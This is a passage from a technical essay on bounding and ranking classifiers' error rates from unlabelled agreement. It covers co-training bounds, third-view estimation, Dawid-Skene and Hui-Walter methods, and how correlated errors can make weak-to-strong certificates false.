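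The formula is also symmetric in the two classifiers, so it can't rank the student above its supervisor.

Part of the weakness in the last row comes from the final step of the proof, which we can improve. Among the examples that $h_2$ labels $i$, those that truly belong to the matching class produce disagreement at the rate $a_i$, which is below one half. The others produce disagreement at a rate above one half, because $h_1$ usually gives them their own class's label. An average of $a_i$ and larger numbers can't be smaller than $a_i$, so

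$$a_i \le d_i \le \hat d_i + \epsilon_i,$$

with no division by the margin. The margin must still be positive, since the argument relies on the matching. For classifiers that label everything, similar reasoning within each true class shows that the total error is at most $d$. If $h_1$ errs at rate $a$ and $h_2$ at rate $b$ in some class, they disagree on at least $a + b(1 - 2a)$ of it, which is no less than $a$ when $a$ is below one half.

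So for classifiers with error rates of 20% and 10%, the upper bound is 26% instead of 54%. This is informative, although it is still more than twice the better classifier's true error. The survey of multi-view learning in *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) credits Dasgupta and colleagues with this simpler result, that the share of unlabelled examples on which the classifiers disagree is an upper bound on each classifier's error. Their stated theorem is looser, but its proof contains the steps needed to prove the simpler result. The simpler result is false without a positive margin, as the two spam filters that let everything through show.

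Partial rules are another way to get something out of weak classifiers. Suppose the classifiers with error rates of 20% and 10% make most of their mistakes on examples where they have little confidence, and that on the 60% of examples where each is confident the rates fall to 2% and 1%. If they decline the rest, the theorem limits the student's error to 3.15% on the examples it labels. Dasgupta and colleagues also derive a bound on total error, which assumes that the rule guesses at random when it would have declined. Ignoring sampling error, the bound for this student is

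$$0.6 \times 3.15\% + 0.4 \times 50\% \approx 22\%.$$

This bound is well below the 54% that the same theorem gives if both classifiers answer every example. A certificate for 60% of the examples is useful only if someone else can deal with the remaining 40%.

### Rare classes

The bound gets worse when one class is rare, even if both classifiers are as accurate as before. If $h_1$ has an error rate of 2% and $h_2$ has an error rate of 1% in each class, but only 10% of examples are positive, the overall disagreement rate is still 2.96%. Among 1,000 examples, $h_2$ labels 108 positive, of which 9 are actually negative, and $h_1$ labels about 11 of those 108 negative. The disagreement rate for the positive label is therefore 10%, its margin is 0.8, and the theorem bounds the error of $h_1$ on positives at 12.5%, while the true error is 2%. The version without the division gives 10%.

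If only 1% of examples are positive and half of the examples that $h_2$ labels positive are actually negative, then $h_1$ agrees with it on exactly half of them. The margin is zero and there is no guarantee, although both classifiers are right at least 98% of the time. Anyone using the theorem should therefore compute the disagreement rate separately for each label. A low overall rate can come almost entirely from the common class, while the rare class may matter more, as with fraud or disease.

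### How many unlabelled examples it takes

The sampling term depends on the number of examples per predicted label and on how the rules were chosen. Take two classes, 95% confidence and two rules that somebody fixed before looking at the sample. There is only one pair to consider, so the rules need no description and the bits drop out of the formula. With 5,000 examples per predicted label,

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.021.$$

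The bounds below are for the classifiers with error rates of 2% and 1%, on a sample in which they disagree at exactly the expected rate.

| Examples per predicted label | Sampling term | Bound in the theorem | Bound without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.066 | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.021 | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.007 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 500,000 | 0.002 | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Most of the excess in the upper rows comes from the estimation method. The sampling term must hold for any frequency, so it is loose for frequencies near zero, which vary much less from sample to sample than frequencies near one half. With 148 disagreements in 5,000 examples, an exact calculation for proportions would give an upper limit of about 3.5%.

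The theorem also allows the rules to come from the same data that we use to check them, but the bound then gets looser with every bit needed to describe the rules. Someone who searches through an enormous number of pairs of rules will find some that agree on the sample by luck, and the bound has to hold for all of them. Suppose the two rules together take a million bits to describe. With 5,000 examples per predicted label, the sampling term is then about 8.3. The margin subtracts twice this number from something no larger than 1, so it is far below zero, and even perfect agreement gives no guarantee. Bringing the term down to 0.02 would take about 870 million examples per label. A million bits is also tiny by current standards. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters, described by listing them, would need about 14 trillion examples per label.

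Dasgupta and colleagues accepted this drawback because they wanted to use the bound as a training objective, which means evaluating it for every pair of rules that training might reach. They proposed an algorithm for decision lists, which are rules that are short to write down and consist of a sequence of tests such as "if this word is present, answer 2". The algorithm starts from a few hand-written seed tests on each view and always extends the list that currently declines more examples. While some label's margin is still zero or negative, it adds the test that raises the margins most. After that, it adds whichever test gives the lowest bound. Finally, it removes tests from the ends of the lists as long as this improves the bound on total error. The paper reports no experiments with the algorithm. More recently, Pan and Woodard also derived a bound with a separate term for the benefit of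 co-training, and proved that each round reduces the error in expectation until it reaches a floor.

None of this is needed to certify a finished student. On a fresh unlabelled sample, the student and its supervisor count as two fixed rules, however many parameters they have, so the sampling term with 5,000 examples per label is again 0.021. Statisticians likewise distinguish bounds computed on test data from bounds computed on training data, which have to account for the search over rules. *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) gives a theorem that combines the two kinds.

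The bits are still useful for a modest amount of selection on the fresh sample. Someone who trains fifty students and keeps the one that agrees best with the supervisor can give each student a name of about 5.6 bits. The sampling term then rises from 0.021 to 0.029, and the certificate is valid for the chosen student. With a million candidates, the term would be 0.043.

The certificate saves more true labels when the claim is stricter. Suppose we want to show, with 95% confidence, that a student's error is below 5%, and that the student and its supervisor have true error rates of 2% and 1%. The theorem's own formula needs about 8,700 fresh unlabelled examples per predicted label. With the simpler bound and an exact calculation for proportions, about 500 per label are typically enough, plus one or two true labels to match the predicted labels to the classes. An auditor who checked the student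 against 200 random true labels and found four mistakes could make the same claim without assuming anything about views. Showing that the error is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audit labels even if the student makes no mistakes on them. The same claim from agreement takes about 3,700 unlabelled examples per predicted label with no disagreements, and views whose independence can be trusted at that level of precision.

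## Why the bound cannot rank the student above its supervisor, and what can

With accurate classifiers and enough unlabelled examples, agreement can show that a student's error is below 5%. But people usually train a student hoping it will outperform its supervisor, and agreement between the two can't show that, even if the student never makes a mistake.

### Disagreement is never below the supervisor's error

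In the previous section, $d$ itself was the lowest ceiling on the student's error. The reasoning behind it also works with the two classifiers exchanged. Suppose there are two possible labels, and that within one true class the supervisor errs at rate $a$ and the student at rate $b$. If their views are independent given the label, they disagree on a share

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) = a + b(1-2a)$$

of the class, which is at least $a$ when the supervisor is right more often than wrong. Averaging over the classes gives

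$$d \ge e_W,$$

with equality only when the student makes no mistakes.

The upper bound on the student's error therefore can't fall below the supervisor's error. If the supervisor mislabels 20% of emails and the student is perfect, they disagree on 20%, and the bound certifies an error of at most 20% for both.

With more than two labels, the supervisor only needs to give the correct label more often than any other in each class. Its agreement with the student in a class is an average of the shares of examples it gives each label, weighted by how often the student picks that label. This average can't exceed the largest share, which is the supervisor's accuracy in that class.

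The "handouts" rule fails this condition because it misses most course pages. Paired with a student that always predicts no, it gives a $d$ of 10%, below its own error of 19%. The theorem rightly excludes this pair because the student never predicts yes.

A cleverer formula wouldn't help either. Suppose that two classes are equally common, that each classifier errs equally often in both, and that the two disagree on 26% of examples. All of these combinations are possible:

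| Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 26% | 0% |

In every row, each classifier says yes to half of the examples and the disagreement is 26%, so the recorded answers look the same.

The argument also works without equal classes or equal error rates. Take any record of the two classifiers' answers, and suppose the supervisor's answers are all correct. Within each true class the supervisor's answer is then constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so the independence condition holds. In this case the student errs at rate $d$, whereas if the student's answers are all correct, the supervisor errs at rate $d$. Both cases produce the same answers, so no valid upper bound on the student's error computed from the answers alone can be lower than $d$.

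The full views contain more information than the answers, but using it to work out the supervisor's error rates requires an assumption such as sufficiency, which already favours the student.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, likewise note that two views can't identify a model's error exactly. They thought an upper bound was likely to exist and listed it as an open question. Dasgupta and colleagues had already proved one for the error rates of classifiers, but the question also covers other ways of scoring a model, such as the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

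Medical statisticians face the same ceiling when they evaluate diagnostic tests. A doctor measures how often a new test is wrong by comparing it with a "gold standard", a method that makes no errors. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, report that about a third of medical articles evaluating such tests had no well-defined gold standard. They warn that if we treat a fallible method as the gold standard, we overestimate the errors of the test we compare with it. The ceiling $d$ is this overestimate, the error rate we would record for the student if we took the supervisor's labels as the truth.

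### When we know the supervisor's error rate

The rows of the table differ in the supervisor's error, so knowing that number is enough to choose between them. If the supervisor errs equally often in both classes, averaging the disagreement over the classes gives $d = e_W + e_S(1 - 2e_W)$, and so

$$e_S = \frac{d - e_W}{1 - 2e_W}.$$

With $e_W = 0.20$ and $d = 0.26$, the student's error is $0.06/0.60 = 0.10$, half the supervisor's. The student is better exactly when

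$$d < 2e_W(1 - e_W),$$

which is the rate at which the supervisor would disagree with an independent classifier of its own accuracy. Here that rate is 0.32, so any disagreement between 0.20 and 0.32 means that the student has improved. A rate clearly below 0.20 would imply a negative error for the student, which is a sign that the two share mistakes.

This calculation requires independence. Without it, we have only the wide range from the first section, which here runs from 6% to 46%. *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees* (Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues, 2021) also starts from this kind of range.

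The formula also assumes that the supervisor has the same error rate in both classes. Consider a supervisor that misses 30% of positives and wrongly accepts 10% of negatives, with equally common classes, so that $e_W$ is again 20%. Suppose a student is wrong on 10% of examples, all of them positives. It disagrees with the supervisor on 24% of examples, and the formula estimates its error at 6.7%. If its mistakes are all on negatives instead, it disagrees on 28%, and the formula gives 13.3%.

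We can correct this if we know the supervisor's two error rates separately. With two fallible observers and one population, Walter and Irwig count five unknowns: two error rates for each observer, and the share of positives. Cross-tabulating the observers' answers gives only three independent numbers. If we know one observer's two error rates, three unknowns remain, and we can solve for them.

The solution uses the covariance of the two sets of answers, which is the share of examples on which both say yes minus the product of their separate yes rates. Write $\beta$ for a classifier's balanced error, the average of its error rates on the two classes, and $p$ for the share of positives. Under independence,

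$$\operatorname{cov}(W, S) = p(1-p)\,(1 - 2\beta_W)(1 - 2\beta_S).$$

The supervisor labels 40% of examples positive. Given its error rates, this share is $0.1 + 0.6p$, so $p$ is 0.5. The student whose mistakes are all on positives also labels 40% of examples positive, and 28% are labeled positive by both, so the covariance is $0.28 - 0.16 = 0.12$. Dividing by $0.25 \times 0.6$ gives $1 - 2\beta_S = 0.8$, so the student's balanced error is 10%. This is its true error, because the classes are equally common.

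### What the formula is worth next to an audit

Somebody has to measure the supervisor's error, and that takes true labels. Suppose we buy 400 audit labels on random examples and find that the supervisor is wrong on 20% of them. This estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The formula magnifies it by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - 2e_S}{1 - 2e_W} = \frac{0.8}{0.6} \approx 1.33,$$

so the estimate of the student's error has a standard error of about 2.7 points, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If we score the student directly on the same 400 labels, the standard error is 1.5 points, and we need no assumption about views. The formula needs about 1,260 audit labels to do as well as 400 used directly.

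Scoring the student directly is more precise whenever the student is better than its supervisor. In that case the magnifying factor is above 1, and the supervisor's error rate, if below one half, has a noisier estimate than the student's because it is higher.

The gap is wider still when all we want is a ranking. At a disagreement rate of 26%, the student is better if the supervisor's error is above 15.4%, so one way to use the labels is to check that. The other ways don't need independence:

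| Use of 400 audit labels | Strength of evidence that the student is better | Needs independence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the supervisor's error and compare it with 15.4% | 2.3 standard errors | Yes |
| Score both on the same random examples | 4 standard errors | No |
| Score both on examples where they disagree | 8.3 standard errors | No |

The student is right on 18 of every 26 disputed examples, so labeling 30 to 40 of them provides as much evidence as using 400 labels to measure the supervisor.

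The formula is therefore useful mainly when the supervisor's error rate is available but the labelled examples behind it aren't. For example, a manufacturer might have checked a test kit on 10,000 patients and published only the error rates. The student's error would then have a standard error of about half a percentage point, and a direct audit would need about 3,200 fresh labels to match that. A published rate also doesn't reveal any answers, unlike the scoring server in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

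The best case is noise added on purpose. Some surveys protect privacy by having respondents randomly flip their answers with a fixed probability. If the answers are otherwise truthful, the designers know the labels' exact error rate, and the errors are independent of everything else about the respondent.

An error rate measured on one population may not apply to another. Walter and Irwig give the example of breast cancer screening, where breast density changes with age, so the error rates of mammography may change too. If the supervisor's error rate was measured on a different population from the one the unlabelled examples come from, the formula will attribute any difference in that rate to the student.

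### Two populations instead of a known error rate

Two populations also make it possible to estimate the error rates when none is known. If the share of positives differs between the populations but each classifier's two error rates stay the same, there are six unknowns, and the two cross-tabulations provide six numbers. Walter and Irwig describe this method for two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the tine. Epidemiologists call it the Hui-Walter paradigm, and *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies it to machine learning classifiers and to data that arrive continuously.

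We can rank the two classifiers by comparing how often each labels examples positive in two datasets with different shares of positives. A classifier with false alarm rate $f$ and balanced error $\beta$ labels a share $f + p(1 - 2\beta)$ of examples positive, where $p$ is the true share of positives. Suppose 10% of the emails in one mailbox are spam and 50% in another. A supervisor that errs 20% of the time in each class flags 26% of the first mailbox and 50% of the second. A student that errs 10% of the time in each class flags 18% and 50%. The student's rate changes by 32 points and the supervisor's by 24, so the student has the lower balanced error. This comparison doesn't require knowing how much spam there is, and the classifiers don't have to be independent. But each classifier's error rates must be the same in both mailboxes, and I expect this to fail often, because whatever makes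 spam more common in one place may also make it harder to recognise.

### Estimating all the error rates from a third view

If we have only one population and no known error rate, we can add a third view. Let $T$ be a third classifier whose inputs are independent, given the label, of those of both the student and the supervisor, and suppose for now that these two are also independent of each other. When each classifier errs equally often in both classes, every pair satisfies

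$$1 - 2d_{WS} = (1 - 2e_W)(1 - 2e_S),$$

and likewise for $W$ with $T$ and $S$ with $T$. We have three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that contain the supervisor and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

$$(1 - 2e_W)^2 = \frac{(1 - 2d_{WS})(1 - 2d_{WT})}{1 - 2d_{ST}}.$$

Suppose we observe these disagreement rates:

| Pair | Disagreement rate $d$ | $1 - 2d$ |
|---|---|---|
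| Supervisor and student | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Supervisor and $T$ | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Student and $T$ | 0.34 | 0.32 |

For the supervisor, $0.48 \times 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36$, whose square root is 0.6, so $e_W = 0.20$. For the student, $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, whose square root is 0.8, so $e_S = 0.10$. The same calculation gives an error of 0.30 for $T$. Although $T$ is the least accurate of the three, including it lets us measure the other two without true labels.

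The square root can also be negative, which would mean all three classifiers are wrong more often than right. We have to rule that out by assumption or with a few true labels, as with naming the classes in the previous section.

Sampling error is modest. In this example, about 2,800 unlabelled examples give as precise an estimate of the student's error as 400 audit labels would, or about seven unlabelled examples per label, but only if the three views are independent.

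The method is much older than co-training. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate how often different observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the right answer. In their example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", starts with a guess at each patient's true state, such as the majority opinion. It uses this guess to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

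Three observers are the minimum for a single population. With $R$ observers and two labels, there are $2R + 1$ unknowns and $2^R - 1$ independent numbers in the data. Two observers give five unknowns and three numbers, and three observers give seven of each. Walter and Irwig show that three is also the minimum when there are more than two labels. Four observers give nine unknowns and fifteen numbers, and the six spare numbers can be used to check the independence assumption, though the check is not very sensitive.

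Walter and Irwig demonstrate the method on chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently recorded whether each man had pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining of the lungs. All three said no for 1,513 men and yes for 34. Radiologists 1 and 3 disagreed on 4.0% of the men, and radiologist 2 disagreed with each of the others on 6.6%.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
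|---|---|---|---|
| Total error, from the three disagreement rates | 2.1% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Total error, from the full model | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| True cases missed, from the full model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, from the full model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The first row applies the three-rate formula to the counts, and the others come from Walter and Irwig's estimates. Readers 1 and 3 almost always agreed, yet each apparently missed about a quarter of the men who had the condition. Only about 5% had it, so those misses barely affect the total. The estimated miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig point out that reader 2 may look worse only because readers 1 and 3 tend to make the same mistakes.

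The first row is slightly too low because the readers don't err equally often in both classes. Suppose three classifiers all miss 30% of positives and wrongly accept 10% of negatives, and the classes are equally common. Each is wrong 20% of the time, but the formula gives 18.4%. Their errors are independent within each class, but positives are harder for all three, so the classifiers are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent overall.

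In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) avoid this problem by using covariances instead of disagreement rates. The covariance of any two classifiers is $p(1-p)$ times the product of their values of $1 - 2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the balanced error. Three classifiers have three such covariances, which give each value of $1 - 2\beta$ up to a common factor that depends on $p$. They find $p$ from the three-way covariance of the classifiers' answers, which is zero if the classes are equally common and positive if positives are rarer and the classifiers are better than chance. Once they have $p$, they can calculate each classifier's error rate in each class.

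### How accurate the estimates have been

Blum and Mitchell returned to the problem with Emmanouil Platanios in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, which solves the same three equations, written in terms of agreement rates, and tests the results against true labels. The data came from NELL (Never Ending Language Learning), a system that decides whether noun phrases belong to categories such as "river" or "beverage". One of its classifiers uses the spelling of the phrase, and the others use the adjectives, verbs or phrases that appear with it on the web.

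Estimates that used three of these classifiers and assumed independent errors missed the true error rates by 2.82 percentage points on average. Some fell outside the range from 0 to 50%, where the true rates had to lie by construction. In several categories the true rates were only a few per cent, so an average miss of nearly three points is large.

A second method uses all four classifiers and doesn't assume independence. Many combinations of error rates and shared errors fit the observed agreement rates, and the method chooses the one in which the errors are closest to independent. Its error-rate estimates were off by 0.49 points on average over 15 categories, and it ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. With 50 unlabelled examples per category instead of about 20,000, the estimates were off by 0.82 points.

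I don't think this second result amounts to a certificate. With four classifiers, the method has 15 unknowns and only 11 equations, so it chooses among the possible solutions by favoring independence. If the classifiers share many mistakes, the chosen solution will be too optimistic, and we can't detect this from the data. The accuracy also varied with the task. Platanios and colleagues tried the method on classifiers that use brain activity to identify which passage of a novel a person was reading. The estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

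A later paper also titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints between categories. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it a fruit, at least one must be wrong, whatever their views have in common. On four data sets, the resulting estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

Steinhardt and Liang extend the three-view method beyond error rates. Their version can check a model that combines all three views, which agreement with the supervisor can't do, as long as the model's score is a sum of one part per view. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the model's size or training, but it grows without limit as the views become less informative about the label.

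They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. To make the views independent, they combined three different images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on these combined images, then dimmed parts of the test images by varying amounts. The method accurately estimated the model's loss from 10,000 unlabelled test images, even when these looked quite different from the training images. The method therefore works when the independence assumption holds, but they had to construct the data to make it hold.

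### Ranking with a third view

Ranking the student and supervisor takes less than estimating their errors. We only have to ask which of them agrees more with $T$.

Take 100 examples from the earlier case, in which the supervisor errs on 20, the student on 10 and $T$ on 30. The supervisor and student disagree on 26 of them, and the student is right on 18. With two labels, $T$ has to side with one or the other. It is wrong 30% of the time regardless of which of them is right, so it sides with the student on $0.7 \times 18 + 0.3 \times 8 = 15$ and with the supervisor on 11. $T$ is acting as an unreliable auditor. A perfect auditor would have favoured the student by 18 to 8. In general,

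$$d_{WT} - d_{ST} = (e_W - e_S)(1 - 2e_T),$$

which here is $0.38 - 0.34 = 0.10 \times 0.4$.

The supervisor and student needn't be independent of each other, because their disagreement doesn't appear in this equation. But the mistakes of $T$ must be unrelated, within each class, to the mistakes of either. Suppose the student reads the same text as the supervisor and has learned many of its mistakes. It disagrees with the supervisor on only 12 of the 100 examples and is right on 11 of them, so it is still wrong on 10 overall. $T$ sides with the student on 8 of the 12 and with the supervisor on 4, so the gap is 4 examples, as before. The formula for the error rates would fail here, but the ranking is correct. This matters for experiments like those of Burns and colleagues, in which the supervisor and the student read the same text.

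$T$ must also be better than chance, and its error rate must be the same in both classes. If the error rates differ, mistakes in the class where $T$ is more accurate count for more. For example, if the classes are equally common and $T$ misses 40% of positives but wrongly accepts only 5% of negatives, mistakes on negatives count for more than mistakes on positives.

| | Errors on positives | Errors on negatives | Total error | Disagreement with $T$ | Covariance with $T$ |
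|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 35% | 5% | 20% | 28.25% | 0.0825 |
| Student | 5% | 15% | 10% | 29.75% | 0.11 |

The student makes half as many mistakes as the supervisor, but the supervisor agrees with $T$ more often because the supervisor and $T$ both miss many positives. Covariance with $T$ ranks the two correctly. By the formula of Jaffe and colleagues, if $T$ is better than chance, the classifier with the higher covariance with $T$ has the lower balanced error, whatever the error rates of $T$ in the two classes. If one class is rare, though, that classifier may still make more mistakes in total.

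With more than two labels, $T$ may agree with neither classifier. Counting agreements then gives the right ranking if $T$ has the same error rate in every class and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong labels. If $T$ often confuses "refund" with "billing", the count will be biased towards whichever classifier does the same.

A weak $T$ is good enough if there are plenty of unlabelled examples. If $T$ is wrong 30% of the time, the gap is 4 points, which is two standard errors at about 650 examples. If $T$ is wrong 45% of the time, the gap is 1 point, and reaching the same confidence takes about 10,000 examples. We can build $T$ without true labels by training it on the supervisor's labels, using only its own view. Like a student trained on an independent view, $T$ then remains independent of the supervisor on fresh examples. Training on noisy labels may leave $T$'s error rates unequal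 in the two classes, so covariance is the safer comparison.

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) contains an identity that shows exactly what the ranking depends on, with or without independence. A classifier's accuracy minus its rate of agreement with $T$ equals the error rate of $T$ minus twice the rate at which both are wrong together. Applying this to the student and the supervisor and subtracting gives

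$$d_{WT} - d_{ST} = (e_W - e_S) - 2\,(e_{WT} - e_{ST}),$$

where $e_{WT}$ is the share of examples on which the supervisor and $T$ are both wrong, and $e_{ST}$ is the same for the student. So if the student is no better than its supervisor but shares one more mistake per hundred examples with $T$, it agrees with $T$ on two more examples per hundred. That is half the gap that a real improvement from 20% to 10% produces in the example above.

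## What happens to the certificate when errors are correlated

Shared mistakes also distort the two-classifier formula $e_S = (d - e_W)/(1 - 2e_W)$. When the student and supervisor get the same example wrong, they agree on it, which lowers $d$ and therefore the formula's estimate of the student's error rate.

Take two equally common classes and let each classifier err equally often in both. If the errors were independent within each class, both classifiers would be wrong on a share $e_W e_S$ of the examples. The error covariance $c$ is the amount by which the real share exceeds this. The classifiers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

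$$d = e_W + e_S - 2(e_W e_S + c) = e_W + e_S - 2e_W e_S - 2c.$$

Putting this $d$ into the formula gives

$$\frac{d - e_W}{1 - 2e_W} = e_S - \frac{2c}{1 - 2e_W}.$$

The formula therefore understates the student's error by $2c/(1 - 2e_W)$. Each percentage point of covariance lowers the estimate by 3.3 points when the supervisor errs 20% of the time, and by 10 points when it errs 40% of the time.

The covariance here is within each class, which matters when a classifier errs more often in one class than in the other. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) calculates the share of examples that two classifiers both get wrong by adding their covariance in each class to the product of their error rates in that class, then averaging over the classes. Platanios and colleagues instead use the product of the two overall error rates. Separate views don't justify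 this, because they make errors independent only within a class.

### A shared cause that neither classifier can see

Suppose a company wants to know whether each customer is asking for a refund. The supervisor reads the customer's email, and the student listens to a recording of the same customer's phone call. These are about as separate as two views can be. But half of the customers explain themselves clearly and half are confused, and a confused customer is hard to follow in writing and on the phone. Let both classifiers err on 5% of the clear customers and 35% of the confused ones, and let their errors be independent among customers of the same kind. Out of 8,000 customers, we would expect:

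| | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clear customers | 3,610 | 380 | 10 |
| 4,000 confused customers | 1,690 | 1,820 | 490 |
| All | 5,300 | 2,200 | 500 |

Each classifier is wrong on 1,600 of the 8,000 customers, or 20%. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 320 customers, but here both are wrong on 500. The covariance of their errors is $0.0625 - 0.04 = 0.0225$, and they disagree on 27.5% of customers.

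Someone who knows that the supervisor's error rate is 20% and assumes independence will calculate the student's error rate as $0.075/0.6 = 12.5\%$. This certificate is false, because the student's true error rate is also 20%. More unlabelled data make the problem worse by shrinking the standard error without correcting the estimate. With 8,000 customers the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the estimate is nine standard errors below the true rate.

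Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they tried to make systems reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a probability model for errors that occur in several versions at once. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, that work shows that independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The later paper also finds that using different development methods makes simultaneous failure less likely.

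In the refund example, the equivalent of using a different method would be having a student for which different customers are hard. If the customers who write confusingly spoke clearly, and those who write clearly spoke confusingly, the covariance would be $-0.0225$. The disagreement rate would rise to 36.5%, and the formula would overestimate the student's error at 27.5%. We can therefore reject a good student when the covariance is negative, or accept a bad one when it is positive.

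### How much correlation erases the student's lead

We seldom know $c$, but we can work out how large it would have to be to undo a favourable result. Setting $e_S = e_W$ in the equation for $d$ gives the tipping point

$$c = e_W(1 - e_W) - \frac{d}{2}.$$

In the example from the previous section, the supervisor errs 20% of the time, $d$ is 26%, and the formula gives the student an error of 10%. The student's true error would equal the supervisor's if the within-class covariance of their errors were $0.16 - 0.13 = 0.03$. Dividing by $e_W(1 - e_W) = 0.16$ gives a correlation of about 0.19. If the errors are more correlated than that, the student is worse than its supervisor.

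The rest of the range follows from the same two observed numbers:

| Mistakes they share, per 100 examples | Student's error | Within-class error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | −0.13 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.09 |
| 7 | 20% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 46% | 0.54 |

Every extra shared mistake per hundred examples adds two percentage points to the student's error. A correlation of 0.19 isn't extreme, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges.

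The tipping point rises as $d$ falls. It reaches a correlation of $(0.5 - e_W)/(1 - e_W)$, or 0.375 for this supervisor, at $d = e_W$, where the formula gives the student an error rate of zero. So if we can't rule out a correlation of 0.375, no disagreement rate of 20% or more can show that this student is better. A rate below 20% would raise the tipping point further, but it would also show that the errors are correlated, so the formula would no longer apply.

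The upper bound on error is sturdier than the ranking. With two labels, and without any assumption about independence or class balance,

$$d - e_S = e_W - 2e_{WS},$$

where $e_{WS}$ is the share of examples on which both are wrong. The student's error is therefore at most $d$ as long as the student repeats no more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. In the refund example it repeats 500 out of 1,600, or 31%, and the ceiling of 27.5% correctly covers its true error of 20%. An illustration in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* falls exactly on the boundary. A classifier and its checker each get two out of four examples wrong and share one of the mistakes. The checker is no better than a coin, yet the rate at which the two agree equals the classifier's accuracy.

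The same equation, with the roles exchanged, applies to the experiments of Burns and colleagues. Their students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so $d$ was below $e_W$. With two labels, this can happen only if the supervisor also makes more than half of the student's mistakes.

### When the third view is not independent

The ranking by a third classifier $T$ tolerates some dependence. If each classifier errs equally often in both classes, the difference in disagreement is

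$$d_{WT} - d_{ST} = (e_W - e_S)(1 - 2e_T) - 2(c_{WT} - c_{ST}),$$

where $c_{WT}$ is the covariance between the errors of the supervisor and $T$, and $c_{ST}$ is the same for the student. If $T$ shares its mistakes equally with both, the last term is zero and the ranking stands. In the refund example, let $T$ err on 20% of the clear customers and 40% of the confused ones. Both covariances are then 0.015, and $T$ disagrees with the supervisor and with the student on 35% of customers. It correctly reports a tie where the two-classifier formula reported a large improvement.

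The certificate becomes unreliable when $T$ shares mistakes with the student but not with the supervisor. Suppose the student and the supervisor both err 20% of the time, $T$ errs 30% of the time, and the covariance between the student's errors and $T$'s is 0.02, which is a correlation of about 0.11. The student then disagrees with $T$ on 4 fewer examples per hundred than the supervisor does, just as it would after a genuine improvement from 20% to 10%. With the same covariance, a student that errs 24% of the time would still disagree with $T$ on 2.4 fewer examples per hundred than the supervisor does, so it would look better despite being worse. Such a correlation could easily arise if $T$ and the student are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

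If $T$ shares more mistakes with the supervisor than with the student, the bias favours the supervisor. A student that still scores higher against $T$ is more accurate than the supervisor, provided that $T$ is better than chance and the error rates are symmetric between classes. If $T$ has to resemble either the student or the supervisor, it's therefore safer to make it resemble the supervisor, because we might miss a real improvement but wouldn't certify a false one.

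Difficulty can also upset the ranking when the student is better than the supervisor on one kind of example and worse on the other. $T$ is more accurate on clear customers, so agreement with it counts for more there. Suppose a student errs on 10% of the clear customers and 25% of the confused ones. Its total error is 17.5%, better than the supervisor's 20%, but it disagrees with $T$ on 35.5% of customers, while the supervisor disagrees with $T$ on only 35%.

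### Agreement about something other than the truth

Two classifiers can also make the same mistakes because each detects a related category instead of the intended one. Mazzetto and colleagues describe a program that should recognise fire engines but flags every truck, and another that flags anything with wheels. Both wrongly flag every ordinary truck, so their agreement isn't evidence that a truck is a fire engine.

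Suppose that 15% of emails look like the opposite of what they are. Some are phishing messages that look like newsletters, and others are newsletters that look like spam. The supervisor and the student each report how an email looks, and each slips on 5% of emails, independently. They disagree on 9.5% of emails, so the upper bound says that neither errs more than 9.5% of the time. Each is in fact wrong on

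$$0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.85 \times 0.05 = 18.5\%.$$

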